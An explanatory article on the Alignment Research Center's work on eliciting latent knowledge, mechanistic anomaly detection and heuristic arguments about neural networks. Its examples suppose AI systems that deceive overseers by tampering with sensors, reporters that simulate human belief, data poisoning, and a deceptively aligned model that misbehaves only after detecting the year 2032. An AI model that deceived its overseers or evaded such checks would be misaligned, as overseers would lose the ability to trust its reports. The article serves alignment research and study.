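# Heuristic explanations and the test of whether an AI's output arises for its normal reason

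## Hidden knowledge and the case for asking only narrow questions

A heuristic explanation accounts for a neural network's behavior based on the network's internal arithmetic, but stops short of mathematical proof. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group, hopes to find such explanations for how AI models behave in training and then check each new output against them. If the explanation does not cover an output, the output was produced in a new way, even if it looks normal, and people have reason to distrust it. The idea belongs to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their developers intend. It grew out of a problem ARC named eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which is how to get a model to report what it knows about the world rather than what its overseers would believe.

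Paul Christiano, who had led work on language model alignment at OpenAI, founded ARC in 2021. He left in 2024 to work on AI safety for the US government and returned as executive director in August 2026. ARC's work is mostly theoretical. One researcher proposes a training method, and another tries to describe a possible situation in which it would fail. ARC rejects the proposal if it finds a single convincing failure, however unlikely the situation. It sets this standard because methods that work for present systems might fail soon after AI becomes more capable than people, leaving little time to find others.

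A neural network takes in numbers, such as the pixels of an image, multiplies and adds them in layer after layer, and outputs a prediction. The multipliers are its weights. A large model has billions or trillions of them, and they stay fixed once training ends. The intermediate numbers that the network computes for a particular input are its activations, and they change with every input. Training usually starts from random weights. An algorithm called gradient descent runs the network on examples, scores its errors (the score is the loss), and adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss. The training distribution is the range of situations the examples come from and how often each kind occurs. Nobody writes down the method that the network ends up using. Developers can see that the loss is low on the training distribution, but many different methods might give the same low loss, and those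 methods could produce different outputs on other kinds of input.

### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with a vault that holds a diamond. The vault has many sensors and actuators, which can combine in complicated ways to stop a thief. The owner can watch the room through a camera but doesn't know how to work the actuators, so an AI operates them. The AI is built around a predictor, a network that takes the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show if the vault carries them out. A search procedure tries many sequences and picks one whose forecast footage people would judge to be good.

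The search selects plans whose footage shows the diamond on its pedestal. Some of these plans keep the thief out. In others, the thief takes the diamond and leaves a convincing fake, or someone tampers with the camera, and the footage looks just as good. Many plans are too intricate for a person to follow, so reading them does not help. The owner could install more cameras and have them watch one another. Christiano and colleagues think this is sensible but don't want to depend on it, because it may fail against a sophisticated enough plan. They also think something is badly wrong with a world in which people keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system.

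Yet the predictor got the footage right. If the camera will show a diamond only because someone has tampered with it, then a network that forecasts this correctly must have information about the tampering somewhere in its activations, and this is the latent knowledge. Christiano and colleagues give a set of signs that together make a strong case for "knowledge", though not a formal definition: the fact is a definite one about the outside world, it has observable effects, some feature of the network's computation reliably tracks it, and the tracking lowers the loss. The signs leave room for dispute, since a predictor might forecast some footage from shallow correlations that have little to do with thieves. In those cases there is nothing to elicit, and ELK requires nothing of the model, because its only requirement is that a model not give an answer when it knows a better one.

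To access the predictor's knowledge, the developers attach a reporter, which reads the predictor's activations and answers questions in ordinary language, such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If the reporter is honest, the owner could reject every plan for which the answer is no, without learning how the theft would work.

### Two reporters that training cannot tell apart

The obvious way to train a reporter is on cases that people can check. Developers would let a weak AI run the vault, so that any tampering is clumsy enough for people to see, and reward the reporter for correct answers. They would then hope that it keeps answering correctly when the plans become too clever for people to follow.

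Two different reporters would pass this training. Suppose the predictor tracks what is at each position in space, while the owner thinks in terms of where the diamond is, such as in the vault, in a robber's pack or out of the country. One reporter, the direct translator, finds the diamond among the predictor's positions and converts its location into the owner's terms. The other, the human simulator, ignores those positions and uses the actions and the forecast footage to work out what a person who saw them would conclude. Both answer that the diamond is there when the vault is undisturbed, and that it is gone when a thief visibly carries it past the camera. They disagree only when a theft leaves no sign that a person could recognize, and nobody can reliably label such a case.

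So the two have the same loss, and gradient descent might arrive at either. If the labels contain mistakes, the human simulator scores better because it reproduces them. Perfect labels only make the scores equal again. Scott Alexander's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, on Astral Codex Ten, explains to lay readers that once the questioner stops making errors, the choice between the truth and what the questioner believes might as well be a coin flip.

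Christiano and colleagues tried several ways to make training favor the translator over the simulator. A person could operate the vault, set out to fool the other people watching, and label the results from inside knowledge. That defeats a reporter that copies a casual viewer, but not one that draws every inference a person could. AI assistants could teach people more about the world so that people could label harder cases, but gradient descent may well acquire knowledge with less computation than any process of explaining it. (A network that predicts how a protein folds could take much less computation to train than one that can tell a biologist why.) Or the developers could penalize complicated reporters, on the theory that a simulator has to contain a whole model of a human. But that model has a fixed size, whereas translation gets harder as the predictor grows, so for a large enough predictor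 the penalty favors the simulator. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for better proposals. Its *ELK prize results* reports 197 entries and $274,000 in awards. Several entries contained tricks or counterexamples that were new to ARC, but most explored approaches it had already considered.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned the tie into a theorem. They describe the AI's surroundings with a causal influence diagram, a graph whose nodes stand for facts about the world, the AI's decisions and its training score, and whose arrows show what influences what. One of their examples is an AI that answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. Whether the sun shone affects those measurements, but the developers have no record of it, so no arrow runs from the sunshine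 to the score. The diagram lets them separate two properties that are easy to run together. An answer y to a question about a variable Y is truthful if Y really equals y. It is honest if y is the AI's own best guess, that is, if

Pr(Y = y | o) ≥ Pr(Y = y′ | o) for every alternative y′,

where o is what the AI observes and the probabilities come from the AI's own model of the world.

They then prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes in training, and an AI can learn the pattern of those mistakes, every AI with the best possible training score simulates the evaluator. They also prove that if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that is indifferent between optimal performers may still produce an AI that simulates the evaluator. They illustrate this with a model that learns to judge whether computer code is correct. An engineer labels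 every training example correctly, so the model may have learned to predict either whether code is correct or which label the engineer would give. These predictions differ only on code with a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice.

The impossibility theorem shows that good behavior on correctly labeled examples cannot by itself guarantee honesty. A guarantee has to draw on something else, such as how the network computes its answers. The theorem doesn't establish how likely the bad outcome is. It assumes that training is indifferent between the two reporters, but real gradient descent has biases, and nobody knows which reporter they favor. In one respect, the real problem is harder than the one in the proof. Friedl and colleagues assume that the AI and its developers describe the world with the same variables, while *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's notice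 announcing the vault example, gives the core difficulty as finding the map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

### What counts as a narrow question

ARC wants an AI to answer narrow questions, which is a weaker demand than full candor. A question is narrow if it already means something to the person asking and the right answer would be clear to anyone who understood what was happening. "Is the diamond in the room?" is narrow when a thief has taken the diamond, no matter how strange the thief's tools are. If someone instead replaces the diamond's carbon atoms one at a time over many years, the question no longer has a clear answer, and ARC would accept either answer from a reporter. "How good are the consequences of this plan?" is not narrow at all. Narrow elicitation also doesn't require a model to teach people concepts they lack, or to mention events they have no way of asking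 about.

Christiano and colleagues deliberately keep the question this narrow. Suppose footage shows people who seem safe and content. The normal explanation is that they are safe and content and a working camera recorded them. But the camera could be facing a screen playing a video, the people could be robots or coached actors, or tiny computers could be controlling some of the people's neurons. In each of these cases, the footage could have shown almost anything, and it looks normal only because someone deliberately made it look that way. The reporter has to distinguish the normal explanation from every alternative, but it does not have to describe the alternative. It could answer "it happened by chance" or "something beyond your understanding caused it", as long as it does not endorse the normal explanation when that explanation is false.

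They apply this even to borderline cases, such as an AI that represents the world as shifting physical fields and may have no notion of a chair. If someone asks it whether this is the chair from a minute ago, it should still answer yes, since the chair looks the same because it is the same chair. If someone had swapped the chair for a carefully matched copy, it would be simply false that the chair looks the same because nothing has happened to it.

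A harder pair of cases concerns a man called Bob, whose head contains microscopic machines. Someone asks Bob for a random number, and he says "seven" because the machines tipped a neuron that way. The reporter may attribute this to randomness, since an ordinary person has no better explanation of why anyone picks seven. Then someone asks Bob for the capital of France. An ordinary person would explain his answer by saying that he learned it and is now recalling it. If a machine has replaced the part of his brain that does the recalling, it is plainly wrong for the reporter to say that he learned the answer in school. The machines are equally alien in both cases, but in the second they have replaced a mechanism that people already rely on to explain what happens.

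The same approach works for a strawberry that an AI has assembled from scratch. We can ask whether it has its taste and color because it grew on a plant, which grew from a seed, which came from another plant, and so on back to plants that existed before the AI had done anything unusual. That question has an answer, even though there may be no fact about whether the object is "really" a strawberry. In general, questions about an object's history have clear answers more often than questions about which word applies to it.

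### Why narrow answers might be enough

A narrow reporter cannot identify the best future, but Christiano and colleagues think there is a good chance that it doesn't need to. If AI systems can keep people alive, well and free to think, people can work out the hard questions about what they want later. Borderline cases matter less than one would expect, because a future that is going well has few of them. If it is unclear whether people are alive or healthy, something has already gone wrong, and an AI can avoid such futures without deciding what "alive" and "healthy" mean in them.

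They sketch how this might guide a very capable AI. Each plan the AI considers leads to a different version of its user tomorrow. The user asks narrow questions about each version, such as whether she ate, whether anyone hurt her, and whether the person on film is really her. If she goes hungry when the AI leaves the door unlocked and gets fed when it locks the door, the user prefers the version who gets fed and delegates to her. This delegate, H₁, chooses her own favorite successor, H₂, in the same way, with the AI predicting what she would say, and H₂ chooses H₃. After many such steps, the AI picks its present action by predicting how much the last delegate would like it. Nobody in the chain has to judge more than a short stretch of life. Questions such as whether an alien form of life has moral value are left to delegates who have had time to learn what they need to decide.

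No AI could forecast in detail the opinions of someone so far in the future, but the argument is that it doesn't need to. Whatever those people want, they will be unhappy to find themselves powerless, so the AI should keep people safe, gather resources and influence on their behalf, and hold these until they decide what they want. A hostile AI would face much the same planning problem, since it also has to acquire resources for later copies of itself to use. The friendly AI only has to work out two more things, which are what its users mean by "safe" and how they would like to change.

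The case for asking only narrow questions rests on assumptions that Christiano and colleagues state openly. It must be fairly easy to keep people safe and reasonably happy while an AI competes for influence, and people must be content with a world in which AI does the basics and otherwise waits. Both the AI and the people must also reason about their situation at least as well as Christiano and colleagues do. Honest reporting would not make any of these assumptions true. If protecting people took a lot of resources, an AI that did not bother would win the competition, even if its competitor reported truthfully. Christiano and colleagues add that research should start with narrow questions even if they prove insufficient, because nobody can yet answer them reliably.

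### Objections to the argument

If each person in a chain of delegation makes a small error in choosing the next, the errors may add up to an outcome nobody would have wanted. Christiano and colleagues reply that people already run this risk, because their choices today shape who they will be tomorrow, and that no one has a better method. The reply is fair but incomplete, because ordinary life does not contain superhuman planners with an interest in where the chain ends up.

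Manipulation is the form of this worry they take most seriously. In their example, someone who wants the world full of paperclips chooses a ten-second advertisement with superhuman care. A man watches it, and five years later he decides paperclips are wonderful and devotes himself to making them. Nothing happened to him on any single day that he would have objected to. Narrow questions will not reveal the manipulation, because the advertisement works through features of his mind that he cannot model and would treat as noise.

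Their proposed defense is to compare many possible futures. Before he watches anything, the man is indifferent between a great many advertisements, and nearly all the versions of him who watched a different one think a world of paperclips would be bad. The AI can therefore discount the version who disagrees without knowing how the advertisement manipulated him. This requires the AI to predict what would have happened if an adversary had acted differently, a difficult task that they grant may go a step beyond ELK. The defense can also fail when the unusual outcome is the healthy one. If most mixtures of gases would slowly drive people mad, averaging over atmospheres would favor the judgments of people who had gone mad. Christiano and colleagues address this with a presumption in favor of the conditions humans are adapted to, and describe the whole defense as a best guess that needs much more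 work. Until someone does that work, narrow elicitation is at most one part of a safe way to choose actions.

Another objection, from Alex Flint and colleagues in *Implications of automated ontology identification*, is that even the narrow questions may depend on human values. They imagine a method that takes a set of easy cases, which people can label without error, and returns a reporter that never answers yes when the truth is no and answers yes in at least one case outside the easy set. The newly answered cases can then join the easy set, and the method can run again. If suitable predictors keep turning up, the process stops only when it has covered every case, so a modest dataset of plain facts yields a reporter that is right about every case, however bizarre.

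That would be odd, they argue, because people extend their concepts to new situations in ways that depend on their purposes. For example, a paragliding event distinguished licensed from unlicensed pilots, and an expert arrived from abroad without a local license. The organizers could reasonably have classified this pilot in several ways, and they chose based on their own purposes. To make such choices correctly, a reporter would need information about people's purposes, which the dataset did not contain.

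Flint and colleagues did not find a formal contradiction, and commenters noticed a weakness in their argument, which begins with cases that have a definite answer and ends with cases that may not. ARC never asked for answers to the second kind. A reporter could answer "ambiguous", and a planner could steer toward futures in which the diamond is clearly safe. This seems to be a sound defense against the charge that narrow elicitation is impossible.

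It does not resolve an example from the same discussion, in which a surgical robot operates on a pet dog and leaves its whole body mirror-imaged, down to the molecules. Every organ is in perfect order, but the molecules of living things are left- or right-handed, so the reversed dog cannot digest any food on Earth and starves within days. An owner who has never heard of molecular handedness asks whether the dog is healthy, and sees nothing ambiguous in the question. "Will it be able to eat?" is just as narrow and would have exposed the plan, if anyone had thought to ask. The delegation scheme might save this dog, because a week later the owner would know that something had gone wrong, but it would not help with harms that are never discovered.

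It is also not obvious when the reporter should answer "ambiguous". Moving a dog across the room or turning it around is harmless, but mirroring it is fatal, while mirroring a diamond makes no difference to anyone who wants a diamond. A rule that sorts these cases correctly seems to need some idea of what people want from dogs and diamonds, or another way to notice that a familiar appearance now has an unfamiliar cause. ARC pursues the second option in its later work, asking whether the evidence looks good through the same mechanism that made it look good in training. The labels make clear what it means in ordinary cases for the diamond to be in the vault or the dog to be well, but many rules agree with every label and still disagree about the mirrored dog and the perfect fake, and nothing in the training data shows which rule is right.

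## What it means for an output to arise for the normal reason

The normal reason for a model's behavior is the mechanism that accounts for that behavior on the training set. A new output arises for the normal reason if the same mechanism accounts for it. Christiano proposed this in November 2022, in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, as a way to tell an undisturbed diamond from a perfect fake without having to define "diamond" or label thefts that nobody can see. Developers would collect ordinary cases in which the diamond appears safe and is safe, and find out how the predictor comes to predict that appearance. When it predicts the same appearance for a new plan, they would check whether it did so in the same way.

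The idea goes back to 2021, when Christiano and colleagues said "reasons" were probably the lead that excited them most, though they admitted they could not say what a reason was. Simpler methods, such as penalizing complicated reporters, were attractive because they avoided that question. A year later, ARC had given up on those methods and turned almost entirely to working out what a reason is.

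### Purpose and mechanism

A forecast that the diamond will stay put is a very specific pattern across millions of pixels. The views from several cameras have to show the same object consistently from different angles, and the object has to keep its position and features from one moment to the next. There are two ways to explain why a predictor produces this pattern.

One explanation refers to the predictor's purpose. Training rewarded it for matching what real cameras show, and they show diamonds that stay where they are. This is true, but it doesn't help the owner, because it explains equally well why the predictor would forecast a doctored image when the cameras are going to show one.

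The other explanation is mechanistic. It shows how these weights produce this pattern on this range of inputs, without referring to how the network was trained. Such an explanation should be possible because the weights alone determine what the network does with an input. Christiano and colleagues give a simple example. Suppose one neuron (a single unit of the network) represents whether the diamond is in the room after ten minutes, another represents whether it is there after eleven, and a large weight connects them. The connection explains why the predictor usually predicts that the diamond will stay. Running the whole network on many inputs would also confirm the pattern, but they treat that as the emptiest kind of reason, "just because".

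The explanation must cover the inputs as well as the weights. If a network behaves well only because some condition always held in training, that condition is part of the normal reason for its behavior.

The normal reason also depends on the model. A crude predictor might treat objects as basic and their properties as persistent. A sophisticated one might simulate physics, so that the diamond is one stable arrangement of atoms among many and keeps appearing on camera because of how light reflects off it. These two predictors could make identical predictions throughout training for different normal reasons. ARC does not expect anyone to prove that a complicated physical simulation makes diamonds persist, so it is looking for a kind of explanation weaker than proof.

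### The formal problem

Let f be a function that takes an input and returns a number. It combines the model with some property of the model's output, such as how strongly the model predicts that the diamond will appear safe. On a training set D, the value of f varies around its mean, 𝔼[f]. Then a new input x* arrives. The problem is to say how much of the difference

f(x*) − 𝔼[f]

comes from the mechanisms that explain the variation on D, and how much comes from new ones.

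For example, suppose f is a score between 0 and 1 with a mean of 0.6, and in training it rises and falls with whether anyone tries to break in and whether the door holds. A new plan scores 1, which is 0.4 above the mean. If the door held in the usual way, the familiar factors explain all of the 0.4. But suppose the door failed and someone put a screen showing a diamond in front of the camera. The familiar factors alone would have brought the score down to, say, 0.1. They therefore contribute −0.5, and the screen contributes the other +0.9. The output is the same in both cases, but the breakdown is very different. (The arithmetic is easy only because the contributions add up. In a real network causes interact, and dividing the credit among them is much of the difficulty of designing a test.)

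This differs from ordinary anomaly detection, which looks for unusual inputs or outputs. In a 2023 interview with Daniel Filan, Mark Xu, who developed the idea with Christiano, gave the example of a factory that measures its widgets and discards any that are far from average on two or more measurements. This method works when the measurements would reveal a bad widget, but not when an AI has made a disaster look normal on every sensor. Xu therefore wants to look for anomalies in how the AI reasons.

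The two methods can disagree in both directions. If a network has learned to add and then receives larger numbers than any it saw in training, the input is an outlier, but the network may add them by the same procedure as before, in which case nothing is mechanistically wrong. An input could also look typical of D while the network handles it in a new way. In one of ARC's examples of a behavior with two possible mechanisms, a language model writes a story in which a character gets a fact wrong. The model could write the same text whether it doesn't know the fact or knows it and expects the character not to.

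### The fake, the camera and the exact replica

Suppose the predictor simulates physics, and the explanation for its forecasts in training is that cameras pick up light reflected from a stable arrangement of atoms. Because the arrangement doesn't change, neither does the light, and each frame looks like the one before.

Now suppose a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. The atoms on the pedestal are different, but the picture stays the same because the robber studied the diamond and made a fake that reflects light in nearly the same way. The old explanation therefore doesn't apply. If the robber tampers with the camera instead, the explanation fails at a different step, because the camera no longer records light from whatever is on the pedestal.

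ARC holds that the explanation also fails in the harder case where a replica matches the diamond atom for atom. The atoms in a diamond normally keep their arrangement because the forces between them resist small disturbances. Removing the whole diamond is an enormous disturbance, and the arrangement is the same afterward only because someone carefully rebuilt it.

Whether the explanation rules out the replica depends on how far back it goes. If it includes only the fact that the atoms have the same arrangement in both frames, the replica satisfies it. To exclude the replica, it must also include why the arrangement persists. An owner who just wants a diamond may not care about the difference, and ARC is not interested in the exact meaning of "steal". But the diamond stands in for a person, and many people would object to an AI that kept them safe by replacing them with copies.

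The predictor must also have taken the swap into account. An exact replica leaves the footage as it would have been without a robbery, so a predictor that overlooked the robbery would make the same correct forecast, and for the normal reason. ARC wouldn't count this as a failure, because it asks a model to report only what it knows. But a verdict of "normal" is therefore evidence about the predictor's reasoning, and about the vault only if the predictor has noticed what matters there.

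### From a mechanism to the meaning of a question

If the definition handles cases like these, it could give narrow questions a definite meaning beyond the situations that people are able to label. The argument has four premises:

1. In every training case in which the diamond appears safe, it is safe.
2. The predictor forecasts these appearances well, and some mechanism in its weights produces the forecasts.
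3. Developers can find an explanation that captures this mechanism.
4. If someone tampers with the diamond or the sensors, the explanation no longer accounts for the forecast.

People could then take "the diamond is safe" to mean "the diamond appears safe for the reason it appeared safe in training". They could use this definition to choose among the many rules that fit the labels. It would also raise an alarm about the mirrored dog. After ordinary surgery, a dog looks like itself because most of its body is unchanged, but the mirrored dog looks that way because the robot has rearranged every molecule to make it do so. But the definition would also raise an alarm if the robot took the dog apart and put it back together correctly.

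To be useful, the definition must also accept things that are safe for new reasons. Vaniver, commenting on Christiano's Alignment Forum post, pointed out that a new cancer drug can't cure a patient "for the normal reason", because there are no earlier cures to compare it with. Christiano replied that the patient should appear healthy on camera for the normal reason, but does not have to be healthy for the normal reason. The definition therefore has to apply only to the link between the patient's health and the picture, not to what made the patient healthy, and separating the two in practice is another problem.

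### Can anyone certify a clean training set?

The first premise requires developers to know that no tampering occurred in cases where they couldn't have detected sufficiently good tampering. Xu raised this difficulty in the interview with Filan and offered only a partial answer. An AI whose weights are still random cannot carry out a coherent plan, so it can't have hacked all the sensors. If the diamond appears safe while this AI is in charge, it is safe. Developers could then ask whether the diamond appears safe for the same reason when a more capable AI is in charge. This might rule out tampering by the AI, but not by human thieves, and an AI that acts at random will seldom produce examples of the diamond surviving a serious attack.

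Christiano and colleagues had considered a similar problem with the labels used to train a reporter. They suggested training an AI critic to point out how a human judgment might be mistaken, and leaving out any case that remained in doubt. This could eliminate most of the data, as long as people were confident about a reasonable number of the remaining cases. They mention that an error rate of one in a billion might be necessary, and do not think it extraordinary. But that rate is demanding because nobody can confirm it by checking a sample of cases. The test that ARC later proposed allows for a little tampering in the training set, but someone still has to put an upper limit on how much there is.

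*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) makes the premise easier to accept by arguing that training has shaped a model's weights to look good to people, and quite possibly to fool them, whereas nothing has shaped the natural world in that way. Developers can therefore learn about the world from samples even if they refuse to judge a model from samples of its behavior. The paper makes an exception for data poisoning, in which someone deliberately plants misleading examples. Poisoning would be especially damaging here, because tampering that was common in the training set would become part of the normal reason.

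### An alien concept of "diamond"

Ramana Kumar, another commenter on Christiano's post, argued that a mechanistic explanation may lose its connection with diamonds. People have a simple explanation for the training footage: there was a diamond, the cameras worked, and the predictor modeled both. The mechanistic explanation is about groups of weights and whatever concepts make sense of this network's organization, some of which may only resemble human concepts. For instance, the network's version of "the same object" could agree with ours throughout training but differ during a clever theft. The mechanistic explanation would then still cover the forecast even though the diamond was gone. Vikrant Varma added that a highly capable robber might exploit the mismatch on purpose.

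Christiano was willing to assume that the AI's concepts are as strange as possible, but doubted that strangeness alone could produce this failure. The kind of explanation ARC wants has to show how the relationships among the activations lead to the forecast, not simply assert that the predictor models diamonds correctly. He asked for a concrete example that specified what had physically happened to make the diamond look undisturbed, and which part of the network would handle both that event and the ordinary case. He couldn't construct one himself and tentatively believed that none exists. If the predictor was just wrong about what the cameras would show, developers could correct it with more training.

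Suppose the alien concept is "something diamond-like is on the pedestal", which covers both a diamond and a good fake. In training, the concept still applies because nothing disturbs the pedestal. In the theft, it still applies because a robber replaced the diamond with a fake, and a predictor that gets the footage right by working this out has taken extra steps. An explanation that covers only how the concept leads to the pixels will miss this difference, but one that also covers why the concept applies will catch it. Christiano's proposal does not require every explanation to be this thorough, since it treats an output as suspect if even one adequate explanation of the training behavior fails to cover that output. But a thorough explanation has to exist, and developers have to be able to find it.

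Philosophical work on explanation only partly settles the matter. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue in *A mathematical philosophy of explanations in mechanistic interpretability* that neural networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract, and that how well an explanation fits a model is well defined. If they are right, the third premise is better supported. However, an explanation might fit a network perfectly because it correctly describes the network's alien concept.

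Kumar also worried that nothing could count as evidence against the proposal. A counterexample would need a predictor that correctly forecasts a safe-looking diamond and "knows" that the diamond is not safe, while the usual explanation for safe-looking diamonds still applies. But if "knowing" this just means that a different explanation is at work, ARC's definition makes such a case impossible without solving the problem.

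Christiano replied that the proposal could fail in many ways. There may be no suitable notion of explanation, no way to tell whether an explanation applies to a given input, or no efficient way to find one. People can also look for counterexamples without using the word "know". A counterexample would be a network that carries out a coherent, complex plan to tamper with sensors, but whose reasoning no heuristic argument distinguishes from the ordinary kind. This answers the charge of circularity, but four years later the proposal was still hard to test. According to ARC's 2026 overview, nobody had stated the hope as a mathematically well-defined conjecture or provided serious evidence for it, and the work had mostly been deprioritized. Without an exact conjecture, critics and supporters can disagree about whether a given example refutes the proposal.

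### Questions that seem to have no answer

In some states of the world, a human question may have no correct answer, and any answer supplied by a definition would be invented. If someone replaces a diamond's atoms one by one, the definition substitutes the question of whether the diamond still looks the same for the normal reason. It does not, because diamonds don't ordinarily keep their appearance through careful replacement of their atoms. Human bodies, however, replace much of their material with age in every ordinary case, so this replacement is part of the normal reason that people go on looking like themselves.

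The substitution can work even when the human concept is mistaken. Christiano and colleagues imagine overseers who believe that miasma, or bad air, causes the flu, and an AI that knows about viruses. If ten people fall ill after a party and the overseers ask whether miasma was present, the AI should say yes, because something real produces the pattern of illness that they attribute to miasma. If a terrorist had instead poisoned everyone on the guest list, the AI should say no, even though the overseers would see the same pattern. Christiano and colleagues consider the boundaries of miasma fuzzier than those of a chair or a diamond, because the theory of miasma doesn't describe anything well, so they would not reject a method for getting such a case wrong.

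The new question can also have borderline cases. The formal problem is to determine how much of a deviation the normal reasons explain, and the answer might be 60 percent. Someone then has to choose a cutoff, which the definition doesn't specify. A cautious owner can reject every doubtful plan, but would lose some good ones.

The test doesn't help with some other questions, because ordinary cases contain no regularity that could fix their meaning. One example, which was never a narrow question, is whether an alien form of life has moral value. No training footage shows people reliably recognizing such value, so there is no normal reason to compare a new case with.

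### Which distinctions matter to people

In August 2026, a critic of ARC's program argued that even a complete account of a network's computation would not show which distinctions in it matter to people. The same computation has endless accurate summaries, and no one can tell from the weights which of them corresponds to human purposes. An assistant that follows an instruction to the letter could be providing good service or being negligent. Which it is depends on what the person was trying to achieve, whether they were mistaken about the facts, and who else the action affects, and much of that information isn't in the network.

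The objection can be answered for narrow questions, because the definition does not rely on the network alone. People choose which behavior needs explaining, such as "the diamond appears safe", and which cases are ordinary. Together these choices pick out one mechanism from the many that a full account would contain. The critic accepted that mechanistic explanations could give strong assurance about limited properties of this sort, such as whether a system concealed information or accessed data it should not have.

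The reply does not extend to human intentions in general. To collect a clean set of cases in which an employee did what a manager wanted, someone must already be able to recognize them, and the critic doubted that "what the manager wanted" refers to one definite thing. People could also fail to ask about the property that turns out to matter, as the dog's owner did. ARC's 2026 overview treats the choice of what to align a model to as a separate ingredient of the program, which its author considers the most neglected one. The author adds that a working test for the normal reason might help with that choice by excluding worlds that look good only because someone has hacked the cameras.

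## Heuristic arguments as explanations that fall short of proof

Testing whether an output arises for its normal reason requires an account of how a network's weights lead to a behavior. ARC hopes to build this account from heuristic arguments, which support an estimate without proving it and can be overturned by further arguments. Mathematicians and physicists have long used such arguments informally. ARC wants a version exact enough for a computer to check, even when the whole argument is too long or too strange for a person to understand.

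### Why neither proof nor sampling will do

A proof would be the ideal explanation of a network's behavior, and researchers have found proofs for some small networks. In *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) mention proofs that networks with one hidden layer resist malicious changes to their inputs, and computer-assisted proofs of how accurately small transformers (the kind of network inside language models) perform simple algorithmic tasks. They think strong guarantees about large networks are out of reach, partly because there may be no short proof for even better theorem-proving software to find.

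Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, use fifteen pool balls to illustrate how much a proof demands. The balls start at random places on the left half of a frictionless table, each moving in a random direction. If their movements are unrelated, each ball soon has an almost even chance of being on either side, so the chance that most of them are on the left after twenty seconds is about 50 percent. A proof would have to deal with every pattern that could upset this estimate. For example, if all the balls start moving parallel to the table's dividing line, they never leave the left half. In a large physical system, an estimate of this kind would also be badly wrong if complex life evolved, so proving it accurate would mean proving that this seldom happens.

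Sampling avoids this difficulty. Developers can run a network on a thousand random inputs and count how often it behaves a certain way. Christiano and colleagues grant that this count is more convincing than a heuristic argument, because an overlooked consideration can't undermine it. But the count doesn't show why the network behaves as it does. Developers would get the same count even if someone had scrambled the network's code to hide how it works.

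Samples also miss rare failures. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a deceptively aligned model, which behaves well in training in order to pursue other goals later. This model acts normally until it detects that the year is 2032, so inputs that look like the present would never trigger the change in its behavior.

Sampling is uninformative because it starts from outputs and infers that something in the network must be causing them, whereas a deductive argument starts from the weights and works forward. Choosing the test inputs by a fixed rule instead of at random would be just as uninformative. Suppose someone wants the total of 2²⁵⁶ terms, calculates a thousand of them, and finds that each equals 7. Sampling would put the total at about 7 × 2²⁵⁶. A deductive estimator would correct its figures for those thousand terms, which hardly affects the total, and go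 on estimating the others from their definitions. Christiano and colleagues admit that they can't define this distinction formally.

### Presuming independence

Their starting point is a rule for guessing how often two things happen together. If we have estimates for the probabilities of A and B but know nothing about how they are related, we multiply:

P(A and B) ≈ P(A) × P(B).

The presumption of independence is the rule that we estimate as if A and B were unrelated until somebody points out a relationship between them, and then revise the estimate. The mathematician Terence Tao described the same rule in 2012 as the "basic heuristic". Christiano and colleagues wanted to know whether it could be part of a formal system.

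The paper illustrates this with twin primes, pairs of prime numbers that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. A random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. If we presume that "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" are independent, both hold with probability about 1/(ln N)², so there should be about N/(ln N)² twin prime pairs up to N. This number grows without limit as N grows, and applying the presumption again gives a probability of 1 that there are infinitely many pairs. Nobody had proved that infinitely many exist when the paper appeared.

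The two events are related, and the estimate can account for this. Any prime x above 2 is odd, so x + 2 is odd too, which doubles its chance of being prime. A prime x above 3 is not a multiple of 3, so x + 2 is a multiple of 3 half the time instead of a third of the time, which multiplies the estimate by 3/4. The factor for 5 is 15/16, and each larger prime has a factor closer to 1. Together, these corrections raise the estimate by about 30 percent.

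The result can still be wrong by chance. Between 10,000 and 10,100, the uncorrected estimate is about one pair, but there are four. The result can also be wrong because the argument missed something important. The same reasoning predicts about N/(ln N)² pairs of primes that differ by one, and infinitely many in total. But one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. The argument assigns probability 1 to a false conclusion because its probabilities cover only chance, not the risk of an overlooked relationship.

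An overlooked relationship can be much harder to spot than this. If we presume independence, we expect the equation a³ + b³ = c³ to have infinitely many solutions in positive whole numbers, with about three of them among values up to a million. A search finds none, but that would happen by chance about 5 percent of the time. The explanation is a formula that turns any solution into a larger one. Careful analysis shows that every large solution must come from a smaller one through this formula, so if there are no small solutions there are none at all, and the estimated probability that a solution exists drops from 1 to 0. Leonhard Euler conjectured in 1769 that a similar equation, a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴, also has no solutions. The heuristic argument predicts infinitely many, very thinly spread, and Noam Elkies disproved Euler's conjecture in 1988.

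Christiano and colleagues sampled from Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory to see how widely heuristic arguments apply. They estimated that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75 percent of the conjectures. They warn against taking this figure too seriously because, without a formal standard for such arguments, they could not check how often they would also find convincing arguments for false conjectures.

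### The heuristic estimator

Mathematicians already have software that checks whether a supposed proof of a statement is valid. A heuristic estimator would do something similar for heuristic arguments. It takes a mathematical expression X and a set of arguments π, and returns G(X|π), its best estimate of X given those arguments. Like a proof checker, it does not look for arguments itself, but unlike one, it always returns an estimate, even when π is empty.

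For example, let X be the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. If nothing is known about the digits, the expected value of each is 4.5, so the estimate of X is 20 × 4.5 = 90. An argument that calculates the first digit, which is 5, changes the estimate to 90.5. The next digit is 4, which brings the estimate back to 90. After twenty such arguments, the estimate equals the true sum, 78.

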